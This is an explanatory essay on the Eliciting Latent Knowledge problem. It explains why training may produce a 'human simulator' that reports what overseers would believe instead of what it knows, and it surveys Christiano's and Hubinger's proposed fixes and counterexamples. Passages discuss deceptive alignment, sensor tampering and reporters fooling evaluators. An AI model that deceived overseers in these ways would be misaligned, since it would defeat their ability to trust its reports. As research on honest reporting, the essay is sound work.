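The distinction between an honest reporter and a human simulator doesn't require a Bayes net. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models under varying qualities of oversight, defines it in terms that apply to any model with an internal state whose judge sees only part of the evidence.

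## Why does training not rule out the human simulator?

Gradient descent adjusts a reporter to bring its answers closer to the training labels, which in ARC's baseline scheme are people's answers. A reporter that predicts people's answers therefore does exactly what it is trained to do. Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

### When every label is right

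Write h(x) for the answer a person gives to training question x, and t(x) for the answer that follows from the predictor's own conclusions. The human simulator answers h(x) and the direct translator answers t(x). If ℓ(a, b) is the loss for answering a when the label is b, then over the training set:

human simulator's loss = average of ℓ(h(x), h(x))

direct translator's loss = average of ℓ(t(x), h(x))

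The baseline scheme uses only scenes that people understand. If people make no mistakes about these scenes, and the predictor understands them too, then h(x) and t(x) are the same for every question, so the two losses are equal.

More easy scenes would not rule out the human simulator, because it and the direct translator give the same answers on them. A better optimiser would reach the lowest loss sooner, but both reporters achieve that loss. Their answers could differ only on scenes that fool people, and the developers left those out because they had no reliable way to label them.

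The outcome then depends on inductive bias, a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and they considered this reason enough to worry.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator who rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce one that reports the evaluator's guesses instead of its own beliefs. In their example, an AI learns to judge code from an engineer's accurate labels and later meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot. "Say whether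 the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think" fit the training labels equally well but give different answers about the new code.

The theorem assumes that the AI and people describe the world with the same variables, so the tie can arise even when the AI has no concepts that people lack. But the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and it doesn't cover training methods that favour honest agents for reasons other than their behaviour in training.

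### When some labels are wrong

Suppose that in 10 of 10,000 training scenes, glare on the camera makes the diamond look missing when it is still there. The people labelling these scenes answer "no" when asked if it is there. The predictor models the light correctly, so the direct translator answers "yes" and is penalised ten times. The human simulator predicts that the glare will mislead people, answers "no" each time, and gets a lower loss. Ten times as much data of this kind would produce ten times as many penalties, and a better optimiser would find the simulator more reliably. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a long list of labels with one error, where "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the whole list better than "tell the truth" because it also fits the wrong label.

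This applies only to errors that the reporter can predict. If a person's finger slips once in a thousand answers for no discernible reason, both reporters miss the slip and incur the same loss. But much human error has a pattern. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling mistakes as partly systematic and looks for their sources in ambiguous items, the tendencies of particular labellers and variation within one person. A model that understood people well could learn such patterns.

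For learnable errors, Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, that every robustly capable agent reports the evaluator's guesses. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest reward it can under any shift in circumstances. The theorem follows almost immediately from this definition, because an honest answer loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong. But it describes an ideal learner, and a real network that stops a little short of the lowest loss might miss a few rare errors and stay honest.

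### The strawberry and the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) gives an earlier version of the argument. It describes an AI that has to learn what a strawberry is so that it can put one on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the AI's webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Her button presses are the labels.

A chain of causes runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, then to the pedestal, to what the second person sees and thinks, and finally to her hand on the button. The people want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but its labels come from the end of the chain, so concepts nearer the end fit them better. If the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, the banana peel explains that label, and no fact about strawberries does. If a convincing plastic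 strawberry gets into the training set, the AI needs a model of what people mistake for strawberries to predict its label.

An AI that had learned "whatever gets the button pressed" might make a plastic strawberry or build a robot to press the button. Letting it test its hypothesis wouldn't help, because it could press the button with no strawberry present and the positive label would confirm the hypothesis. The problem may also appear late, since an AI that knows about strawberries but not about the person labelling them can't yet learn the wrong concept.

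Yudkowsky was writing about an AI's goal and ARC about a reporter, but in both cases the label depends on what a person believes about the fact. He considered forbidding the AI to explain the labels in terms of the labeller, perhaps on the grounds that such explanations are too complicated. He feared that the AI would then build a model of the labeller into its concept of a strawberry. Even so, he didn't think the problem looked impossible for machine learning.

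He concluded that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, the best classifier will always model the labeller. This holds only if the labels contain some predictable errors. Without them, "strawberry" and "what the labeller takes for a strawberry" fit the training data equally well, which is the tie that ARC described.

### Repairing the labels

Christiano and colleagues proposed several ways to deal with bad labels. They thought these were promising but ran no experiments on them.

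A loss that rewards matching a person's answer word for word penalizes an honest reporter whenever it phrases something differently. One fix is to compare answers instead. For each answer A, the developers generate an alternative A′. They give A a loss of 1 if a person judges it unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise. If the labels are good enough, an honest answer will never be judged unambiguously worse.

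Probabilistic answers are harder to judge. If a reporter gives a 10% chance that the diamond stays in the room and it does stay, the reporter has not clearly made a mistake, because unlikely things happen. The reporter can instead answer questions about one possible course of events at a time, sampled from the predictor's distribution, so that each answer is yes or no. The share of yes answers across many samples estimates the probability.

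Another proposal is to train an AI critic to point out how the person's judgement might be wrong. If its caveats leave the person unsure, the person makes no judgement and the honest reporter is not penalised. This is fine as long as enough confident judgements remain. Christiano and colleagues expected the critic's job to be fairly easy, because the only errors that matter are those the model could predict. In an earlier example from Christiano, a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from view. If the model doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong count does no harm. If it knows about the chair and knows why people overlook it, it has what it needs to explain the mistake.

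A critic might instead invent convincing stories about why people are wrong. Christiano replied that training would neither penalise such stories nor favour them over true ones. So inductive bias would again determine which kind the critic learns to tell.

The last proposal is to save the most careful checking for the examples that need it. If a few examples determine whether training produces the honest reporter or the simulator, developers could look for them with influence functions. These estimate how much each training example affected the model's behaviour on other inputs, so developers could search for examples that had a large effect on cases where the two reporters disagree, then relabel or remove them. They would need some cases of disagreement that were kept out of the training set.

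### Why ARC put inductive bias first

These measures only protect the honest reporter from unfair penalties, so even if they work perfectly, the two reporters again score equally well in training. This is the main reason Christiano and colleagues considered inductive bias the more plausible fundamental obstacle. The training method would have to change even if the labels were perfect, and it is hard to say what data a new method will need or how many errors it can tolerate until someone knows what that method is.

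Earlier in 2021, Christiano had given a reason to expect the tie to break the wrong way. He supposed that training favours models with short descriptions, so that a model that takes k bits to specify gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Then he made up some numbers:

| What the model does | Bits for the world model | Bits for the part that answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1,000,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
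| Predicts people's answers | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

As with M* and BAD, the honest part is longer because it has to put the model's internal state into words, and the meanings of words contain a lot of detail that can't be compressed. The other part only has to find people's answers in the world model.

The two models' total description lengths differ by less than one part in a hundred million, but their relative weight depends only on the absolute difference in bits. A difference of 9,000 bits gives the model that predicts people's answers 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest model.

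Gradient descent adjusts parameters in small steps rather than choosing from a list of programs by length, so one commenter objected that it was unclear what "spending bits" meant. Another answered that a common penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting values is equivalent to assuming a bell-shaped distribution over them. That assumption makes some networks more probable than others before training, but it doesn't make shorter programs more probable. The calculation is best read as a warning that a small extra description length for translation could decide the outcome. Christiano first tried to recover the 9,000 bits by letting the honest part shorten the description of the rest of the model.

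The same arithmetic gives the number of label errors needed to cancel an inductive bias toward the honest reporter. Suppose some future training method gave the honest reporter a lead of 9,000 bits instead, and each reporter puts 99% of its probability on the answer it gives and 1% on the alternative. Each predictable labelling error then reduces that lead by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, so about 1,360 errors eliminate it. At one such error per thousand labels, this takes about 1.4 million examples.

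Christiano and colleagues call the number of errors that a method can tolerate its margin of error. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is clearly safe. Training on a billion examples without a single error would need an error rate of about one in a billion, which they thought might be achievable with enough care. But learning from fewer examples helps only if the method that makes this possible doesn't favour the simulator. Letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor might favour the simulator.

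### Borrowing a model of people or building one

The figure of 1,000 bits assumes that the predictor already contains a good model of people, which the reporter can reuse through weight sharing, where two parts of a network use the same parameters. Christiano chose his numbers with this case in mind, and Yudkowsky implicitly assumes it in his strawberry example.

A predictor of something like protein folding might contain no model of a person for its reporter to reuse. The reporter would then have to build one from scratch, which would take more than 1,000 bits but might still take fewer than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life. An honest translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object a person can name. A simulator needs only the rules that people use to reason about those objects, such as how fast they move and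 what happens when they collide. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules grow more slowly.

ARC studied the simulator that builds its own model of people because it looked harder to prevent than one that uses the predictor's model. If developers block access to the predictor's model, the reporter can still build its own, and doing so may still be simpler than answering honestly. Preventing this would require some pressure other than a preference for simplicity. The two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other ways, so a method that worked against the first would probably work against the second.

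Christiano and colleagues doubted that the problem gets easier when the predictor models people. An honest reporter that uses words correctly does give information about how the modeled people talk, but the human simulator captures how they answer questions just as completely, and in fewer bits.

### Overfitting, bugs and deception

An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same kind. Developers detect overfitting by testing the model on labelled examples held back from training. The human simulator passes this test because the same people labelled both the training examples and the held-back ones. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with ordinary classifiers in which the same artificial errors were added to the training and validation labels. The models appeared to perform well even when up to 25% of the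 labels were wrong.

Training may produce a human simulator even when the code computes the loss correctly and gradient descent minimises it as intended.

Deceptive alignment is a more elaborate failure than the human simulator, in which a model with a goal of its own behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano wrote that he was often thinking of models that simply want a low loss, rather than models that seek one to gain influence. A human simulator may not even want a low loss.

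A comment thread on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, another of his posts from 2021, sets out how much extra reasoning deception requires. A model might do any of the following:

- report its beliefs honestly;
- predict its trainers' judgements, using whatever it already uses to predict people, and answer accordingly;
- decide to do well in training, and work out from there that it should predict its trainers' judgements;
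- decide to do whatever is useful for almost any goal, and conclude that this includes doing well in training;
- start from a long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and reason through all the intermediate steps.

Every dishonest route ends with the model predicting its trainers, so predicting them directly takes the least reasoning. Someone discussing this with Christiano suspected that even rudimentary general reasoning about goals might be simpler than a specific disposition to please people. Christiano offered to bet strongly against this for the language models of the time. But he expected training to favor long-term goals eventually, because almost any such goal would lead a capable enough model to please its trainers. He was unsure how honest reporting compared with direct prediction.

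### What the optimists expected

Christiano called the baseline approach the naive training strategy. After seven years of talking to machine learning researchers, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected some strategy of this kind to make smart enough models report their beliefs honestly. They hoped that honest answering is a natural thing to learn. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano disagreed with them mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

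Even if honesty and human simulation achieve equal loss, an optimist can expect training to produce a model that answers honestly, especially as models get stronger. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed testing this on knowledge that a model demonstrably already uses. For example, a model that predicts French text well must use the tone of a sentence. Developers could train it to answer questions about grammar and definitions, then ask about tone. If it failed, it would be hard to blame a lack of knowledge, and Christiano would doubt anyone who expected future models to succeed just because they were smarter. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50%. A commenter was more than 80% confident that the result would be negative.

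The same commenter pointed out that such a result would not affect another reason for optimism. People may be able to supervise nearly every question that matters if AI systems summarise the arguments and break hard questions into easier ones, in which case little depends on how a model generalises to questions that nobody can check. Christiano agreed that his experiment wouldn't count against this view, though he thought such supervision would be inadequate in some cases.

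He was also more hopeful about a version of the experiment that penalised implausible answers to the questions people couldn't check. Each check would rule out some bad policies. He pictured the policies that passed every check as isolated from one another, though he thought this too optimistic if taken literally. There might still be many of them, but the honest one might be the easiest to learn. The commenter thought that policies with every degree of inaccuracy between complete honesty and coherent invention might also pass. The human simulator is especially hard to catch with plausibility checks because, by definition, it gives the answers a person would believe.

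## Why did the first attempted repair fail?

In the summer of 2021, before ARC published the SmartVault example, Christiano proposed a way to close the 9,000-bit gap between an honest model and one that predicts people's answers. It changes the inductive bias and keeps most of the labelling the same.

### Making the honest answers pay for themselves

The honest model contains two descriptions of language, one in the part of its world model that predicts what people say and one in its rules for putting its own conclusions into words. Christiano wanted to specify the rules of language first and use them to shorten the world model's description of people.

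In his scheme, one world model feeds two output parts, called heads. The honest head translates the world model's conclusions into words, while the imitating head predicts a person's answer. The developers also need a set of questions that they are confident people answered correctly, because the two heads should agree on these.

Christiano described the scheme as a random process that generates models in two stages. The first stage draws both heads and about half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. The second stage draws the rest, and the process redraws it until the heads agree on the trusted questions. Training then looks for the model that this process was most likely to have produced, given the data.

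Redrawing makes some models more probable. Let a be the first stage, b the second, and p(a, b) the probability of drawing both without any redrawing. With redrawing, the probability of a model that passes becomes

p(a, b) / p(heads agree | a)

Suppose an honest model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a dishonest one with 1 in 100. If a tenth of second stages make the honest model's heads agree, redrawing raises its probability to 1 in 100. Redrawing doesn't raise the probability of a dishonest model with two imitating heads, because its heads agree whatever the people in its world model are like.

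Christiano reused his made-up figures of N bits for the world model, 10,000 for the honest head and 1,000 for the imitating head. He assumed that a randomly drawn person is as likely to use language correctly as a randomly drawn honest head, which is a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Requiring agreement therefore saves 10,000 bits:

- Stage one costs N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000 = N/2 + 11,000 bits.
- Stage two costs N/2 − 10,000 bits.
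- The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the dishonest model.

A commenter thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads, which would leave the honest model 1,000 bits behind. Christiano replied that the imitating head's 1,000 bits only specify where to look up a person's answer and don't affect how likely a random person is to answer correctly.

An ordinary preference for short programs could in principle lead to the same reduction in length, but the resulting program would have to search for a matching second stage every time it ran. Christiano's scheme does the search during training instead. He was fairly optimistic that gradient descent could approximate it by alternating small updates to the two sets of parameters.

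The scheme can't do better than a tie. If agreement ever saved more bits than it takes to specify the honest head, a model could get the same saving with fewer bits by building a copy of that head into its simulated people. The 10,000 bits also depend on the assumption about random people. If random world models tend to contain people who speak correctly, agreement is less surprising and saves fewer bits.

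### Breaking the tie

To favour honesty, Christiano added a second way of labelling. In the simple process, a person in the scene answers the questions. In the complex process, the developers collect camera footage, computer records and answers from many people, then work out the best answer they can, perhaps with help from AI.

The heads have to agree only on a small dataset where the simple process is right. The first head, whose answers the developers will use, also has to fit a larger dataset that includes some of the simple process's mistakes, with the complex process supplying the correct answers. Christiano suggested adding perhaps one such example for every ten in the small dataset.

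He supposed that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex one 2,000, and answering honestly 10,000. The possible pairs of heads then compare as follows:

| First head | Second head | Total cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | N + 2,000 |
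| Predicts complex process | Honest | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | N + 10,000 |
| Predicts simple process | Any | Fails on the larger dataset |

The remaining pair, whose first head predicts the complex process and whose second predicts the simple one, takes at least 2,000 bits before subtracting any saving from agreement between the two processes. It does worse than the best honest pair only if that saving is less than 1,000 bits. Christiano thought a saving that small was plausible, because the processes usually agree anyway.

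The honest model's advantage therefore depends on the complex process being harder to predict than the simple one. If predicting either process took 1,000 bits, a model that predicted the complex one would need N + 1,000 bits and would again tie with the honest model. Christiano's best reason to expect a difference was that the complex process could use AI helpers as large as the model, which the model couldn't easily simulate. He called the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

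### What Hubinger found

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worked through the idea with Christiano and published an analysis that summer, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021). He examined only the tie, not the second labelling process. He treated it as a game in which a defender proposes a way of weighting models and an attacker describes a dishonest model that does at least as well.

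He first asked whether the problem was real. An ordinary preference for simplicity might be enough to favor the honest head, because that head could reuse what the world model knows about human language. He thought this very plausible, but it would fail if the world model represented people neuron by neuron, with no rules of language to copy. It could also fail if those rules came mixed with people's mistakes, because an honest head that copied the mistakes would itself be an imitator.

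To find attacks, Hubinger rewrote the two heads as one output head and one check that the second stage must pass. In the honest model, the check is that the honest answer matches the person's. But a dishonest model can include its own check, and any check that is short to state and hard for a random second stage to pass saves bits, even if it has nothing to do with honesty.

One dishonest model leaves the whole world model to the second stage and checks that it is logically consistent. Random world models rarely are, so this check saves many bits. The honest model can check for consistency as well as agreement, but the two savings may overlap. If consistency alone fixed 4,000 of the 10,000 bits of language, agreement would save only the other 6,000, and the honest model would end up 4,000 bits behind. Hubinger hoped to fix this with several rounds of checks, so that the honest head could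 also benefit from the consistency check, but he hadn't fully worked it out.

In a stronger attack, the dishonest model checks that its world model can predict one part of each training input from the rest. Passing this check requires most of a correct world model, probably including an understanding of natural language, so the agreement condition saves almost no further description length. Hubinger considered this essentially fatal to Christiano's original version.

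His repair was to run the check over all possible inputs. To get the same saving, a dishonest model would then have to specify which inputs are realistic, which may take about as many bits as specifying a world model. In practice, developers might train another network to search for inputs that fail the check.

People will often be confused by arbitrary inputs, though, and an honest answer should then differ from theirs. So the repaired check applies only to questions that the person in the world model should be able to understand. But if the second stage describes a person who understands nothing, no question qualifies and the model passes automatically. Agreement then saves no bits to offset the honest head's 10,000. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and judged it basically fatal to the repaired version. He thought the solution might be to define the qualifying questions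 without using a model of a person, for example as basic facts about the world.

Two other problems looked more manageable. Christiano had split the world model in half because a common penalty on parameter size is lowest when a calculation is spread evenly over the parameters. That split may not suit the honest model, which needs the first stage to contain everything except the people. Hubinger suggested networks that can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size. The other problem is that the second stage can simplify the people. Modelling what someone would do after living for a million years might be complicated, so the second stage could describe people who never choose to live that long. Hubinger adapted one of Christiano's techniques to halve the gain from such changes, and suspected that repeating it would reduce the gain further.

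A commenter raised a different difficulty, which applies to open questions. An honest model asked how to design a chair has to choose among many true answers. If its answer must match a person's, it has to predict which one the person would choose, and the honest head starts to resemble the imitating one. Christiano proposed requiring only that the honest answers look plausible to people, and using debate to settle which true answer is most useful. He also thought other problems were more likely to make this whole family of approaches fail.

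### When the map costs more than the person's model

Christiano had meanwhile found a counterexample that doesn't depend on the AI having any other reason to model people. Suppose the AI describes the world in terms quite unlike ours. It then needs the map c to answer honestly, but only people's world model W to imitate them.

Applied to this case, the honest version of the two-stage scheme learns the AI's world model W′ with a gap where the people go, together with c and the rules for putting human concepts into words. It then fills the gap so that the people's answers agree with the honest ones. The dishonest version learns the same incomplete world model and the same rules. It then fills in the people and W, on the condition that W and W′ describe the same world. Most of the cost is common to both, so the comparison comes down to

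cost of c, against cost of W given that it must fit W′.

W′ and c together nearly determine W, because translating the AI's histories into human terms gives roughly the human picture of the world. So specifying c is an indirect way of specifying W, which the dishonest version specifies directly. People plausibly arrived at W by something like a search for simple models that predict well. If so, a preference for simplicity makes W about as easy to specify as it could be, whereas nothing selected c for simplicity. Agreement no longer makes up for this difference, because the dishonest version has a strong consistency condition of its own.

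Christiano found this conclusion very plausible in the abstract, but he thought the argument was a little shaky and wanted to test it on specific examples. One such example, ARC's later Game of Life case, shows that the conclusion can hold, but not that it will hold in a trained network.

One possible fix is to make c save at least as many bits as it takes to specify, much as the honest head was supposed to. Christiano and colleagues returned to this idea in December with the example of an AI that thinks in quarks. The reporter might specify only that a diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. Training would then search for an arrangement that fits everything else people believe about diamonds, so the reporter wouldn't have to store those beliefs. But the search would return a human simulator unless the specification ruled one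 out, and Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether a simple specification could.

Another possible response is to keep information about people away from the AI. Christiano pointed out that the answers used to train it already reveal a great deal about how people see the world, and thought enough information would probably leak from other sources too. He also distrusted any safety measure that relied on hiding fixed facts from an increasingly capable system. He conceded that withholding the information would break his particular arguments for why the problem is hard, and he kept the idea as a fallback.

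### Is an ontology mismatch tolerable?

Even a perfect translation c may leave out something important. Christiano imagined an AI that builds tiny machines for which people have no concept. In the translation, people seem to be in control, but computers made of these machines are actually steering the future.

He thought people could cope with this if their AI was as capable as its rivals and answered honestly about things they do understand. As in his strategy-stealing argument, people could put off judging the machines as long as they themselves stayed safe and kept thinking well.

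The machines could still corrupt that thinking, but only through effects that people can describe in their own concepts. Suppose they slightly alter events in the brain that people regard as random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Even without understanding the mechanism, people could see that these supposedly random events consistently favour paperclips. If the AI is causing the bias, or knows enough to prevent it, it has information about the pattern that people could ask for.

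One objection was that the harm might take decades to appear, while the AI forecasts only a few weeks ahead. Christiano replied that an AI using the machines to cause long-term trouble must be reasoning about their long-term effects, and people could ask for its conclusions without learning what the machines are. If the machines' own computers did the reasoning, the AI would still have to simulate them or understand why their actions have the effects they do. Getting honest answers might be hard in either case, but he didn't attribute that difficulty to the mismatch.

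All of this depends on truthful answers about consequences people can recognise, which the human simulator won't give if the machines also control the cameras. So Christiano set aside the problem of explaining alien concepts and concentrated on corrupted observations, where the question can be as ordinary as whether there is a cat in the room.

### Trying to use continuity

Christiano's most appealing idea for finding c was to exploit the way the indirect map c* jumps between answers when the hacked video changes slightly. He considered changes that people can describe, such as turning the camera a little to the left. Let f(t, s) be what happens to a history s in the human model under change t, and f′(t, s′) the same for the AI's model. A good translation should give roughly the same result whether the change comes before or after it:

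c(f′(t, s′)) ≈ f(t, c(s′))

Suppose a hacked camera is playing a recording of a cat, and somebody turns the camera left. The recording doesn't change, so when c* translates the history after the turn, it gives a real cat and a camera that hasn't moved. When c* translates the history before the turn and the human model then applies the turn, the result is a real cat and a camera pointing further left. The two results differ, so c* fails the test. With the intended map, both orders give a hacked camera that someone has turned.

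The test needs f′, but nobody has a list of which changes inside the AI's model correspond to turning a camera. Training would have to learn f′ along with the translation, and it could do so by using c* to carry the human idea of turning a camera back into the AI's model. It might then learn an f′ in which "turning" a hacked camera leads to a history where the recording shifts too, so c* would pass the test. Christiano could avoid this by assuming that small changes to the AI's internal state always represent small changes in the world, but he thought such assumptions were very brittle, and he found no way to make the idea work.

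## Why did better training labels not solve it?

A reporter could match every label in ARC's baseline scheme by predicting what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would conclude. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for scenes that would fool an observer but where the developers could learn the truth in some other way. The human simulator would get these scenes wrong during training, so it would score worse than the direct translator.

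*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers three sources of better labels. For each one, it assumes that the practical difficulties can be overcome, but the breaker still finds a dishonest reporter that fits the labels.

### Labels from the person who did the tampering

In the first scheme, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to tamper with it in ways that will fool other people, then answers the questions about what happened. She is hard to fool because she chose the actions for their effect.

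Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around number 9. An observer who sees the video and the actions checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the camera is fine. An observer who checks three vulnerabilities at random will miss the right one 97% of the time. A reporter that predicts the observer's answer will therefore disagree with the operator's label on nearly every scene of this kind, while the direct translator will agree with that label whenever the predictor has inferred what she did.

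The operator and the observer have the same model of the world, so the observer would understand the operator's plan if she explained it. The breaker therefore describes a reporter that still reasons with the human model but searches it much more thoroughly, checking all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter finds number 9 and gives the operator's answer.

No reporter could do this search perfectly. For example, an observer as clever as the person who encrypted a message might still need an astronomically long time to decrypt it. But the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecast the footage, it presumably identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches the human model as well as the predictor does should identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator will also give the wrong answer. In both cases, the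 direct translator does no better in training than the reporter that searches the human model.

The two reporters give different answers when the strong AI uses knowledge that people don't have. For example, it might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. The reporter won't find this attack however carefully it searches the human model, because that model doesn't include the relevant physics. Predicting the operator's answer wouldn't help either, because a person who carried out such an attack would probably have stumbled on it by accident and would be as surprised as anyone watching.

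### AI assistants that extend human knowledge

The second scheme is to teach people what they are missing. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" loosely for all the ways people improve their understanding, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI assistants could help people do this faster and on a larger scale.

The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Debate and iterated amplification are attempts to prevent this, but nobody knows whether they work for very capable systems. ARC assumed that they do, so that the assistants would do science and report the results as honestly as they could. Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to these methods, and he thought the most severe difficulties remained even if the methods worked.

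People first learn as much as they can with the assistants' help, then operate the vault and label the results using what they have learned. An operator who understands how to corrupt the memory can stage that attack and label it correctly, so a reporter that uses only the original human model will answer incorrectly about it.

This time the breaker replies that gradient descent may learn some kinds of knowledge with much less effort than people would need. Gradient descent makes any small change to the predictor that lowers the loss, whether or not anyone could explain why it helps, while people extend their knowledge through changes they understand. There is no particular reason why the two processes should learn the same things with the same effort.

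Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. They imagine a more powerful successor and compare it with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could easily cost far more to train. In that case, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people might know little about these networks except that their predictions were good.

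### The unaligned benchmark

This reply depends on a limit on computation. With unlimited computation, developers could keep training assistants until people had caught up with the predictor. ARC rules this out by requiring that an honest system take about as much computation to train as an ordinary one. Christiano and colleagues use the term "unaligned benchmark" for the ordinary system, which a developer would build without trying to make it honest.

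Ideally, the extra cost would grow more slowly than the cost of the benchmark. If it grew with the square root of that cost, a benchmark that cost 10,000 units would need 100 more, or 1%, and one that cost 100 million units would need 10,000 more, or 0.01%. A method that always doubled the cost would fail this test however honest its reporters were, because a competitor could halve its costs by leaving the method out.

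Suppose the benchmark takes 100 units of resources to build, and assistants able to explain everything it knows would take 1,000. If developers can add only a few units, people will understand only part of what it knows. The breaker's new reporter does the best inference it can in the best model of the world that people could reach with those resources. As far as people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. It fails when the strong AI tampers with the sensors by a method that even this improved model doesn't cover.

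### Letting people adopt the best model

If gradient descent is good at finding models of the world, people might use it to improve their own. The third scheme does this through imitative generalisation, Christiano's idea of searching for the model that would make people the best predictors.

Let z be a proposed change to a person's picture of the world. Each training example consists of what a person would see beforehand, x, and what the camera then recorded, y. The search looks for the z with the highest score:

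score(z) = log₂ P(z) + Σ log₂ P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the change z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to what the camera recorded if they accepted the change. The sum runs over the training examples. There are too many candidates to ask people about each one, so developers train networks to predict people's answers and use these networks in the search. People then use the highest-scoring z to make predictions or label new cases, with help from AI assistants if the change is too large to understand alone.

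The first term brings in human judgement. In the earlier example, where every photographed boat is on water, "a boat has a hull" and "a boat is anything photographed with water" fit the training labels equally well, so their second terms are equal. If a person gives the hull idea a probability of 1/8 and the water idea 1/1,024, their first terms are −3 and −10, and the search chooses the hull idea. Training a network directly on the photographs includes no such term to favour the hull idea.

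For the SmartVault, ARC hoped that the search would add knowledge people were missing, such as how transistors behave, without changing their ideas of diamonds and robbers. The operator could then stage attacks that people could never have discovered through science within the budget, and label them correctly. This would catch the reporter that had beaten the second scheme.

### When the model has no diamond in it

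The search selects for predictive accuracy, and the most accurate model may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. The operator can use such a model to forecast what the camera will show, but not to find out whether the diamond is still there. The search might also keep the familiar names but change what they refer to, which would be at least as bad and harder to notice.

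The preference for plausible changes may not prevent this, because the penalty for strangeness applies once, while the reward for better predictions grows with every example. Suppose a model without diamonds strikes people as so strange that its first term is 10,000 bits worse than a familiar model's, but it predicts each video better by a tenth of a bit. The two models are level after 100,000 videos, and the strange one is 90,000 bits ahead after a million.

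People might need gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as how transistors behave, and could keep their ordinary understanding of everything else. ARC set this hope aside because it was preparing for systems that quickly build broad, useful models of the world that people can't understand.

### The code of a simulated universe

Having the model still helps. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to living in a simulated universe whose alien creators hand over its code, a computer to run it on, and a renderer that lets people watch themselves on video. It might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code. Finding which parts of it correspond to tables and people might take only a few years, because researchers could watch the simulation step by step. Once they found the true correspondence, it might be obvious that it was right.

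This gives some reason to think the problem is soluble. If people could reliably recognise the right correspondence, developers might be able to turn their method into a loss and train a reporter on it. Developers would probably never have time to apply the method by hand, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to be convinced that a team with enough time could do so for any model it might receive, and they couldn't say how.

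Better labels have the same problem as the baseline scheme. People can check a proposed correspondence on scenes they understand, but a human simulator can pass every such check by rendering the video, working out what a viewer would conclude, and naming the parts of the code accordingly. Researchers can also look at how the code works, which a viewer can't, but they would need to know what to look for. ARC concluded that better data would not be enough and that training would also have to favour honest reporters in some other way, such as by penalising features of the dishonest ones.

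### Could science keep pace?

The weakest step in this sequence is the claim that gradient descent can learn things that people, even with AI assistants, can't learn with similar resources. If people with assistants could learn everything the predictor knows with similar resources, and the assistants were as honest as ARC assumed, the second scheme would work because people would understand any attack that the predictor understood. No one would need to search for an unfamiliar model.

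Christiano and colleagues note that a builder could challenge the claim by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. They call this a valid reply, but don't see how the builder would support it. Whenever the builder asked whether people could learn some fact by a particular method, the breaker could say no without contradiction. So the claim stands because nobody has refuted it, which is enough under ARC's rules but isn't evidence that it is true. ARC also thought that science might well succeed in some cases. For example, if an AI thought in terms of a deeper physics than people do, scientists could track how the new structures make up the old ones.

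The protein example is easier to examine now than it was in 2021. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied three folding networks, including a reimplementation of AlphaFold2. They focused on two common shapes, the helix, which is a coil, and the hairpin, where the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. They copied the internal state for a hairpin in one protein into the network while it was processing a helix in another. In about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts, the predicted shape changed to a hairpin.

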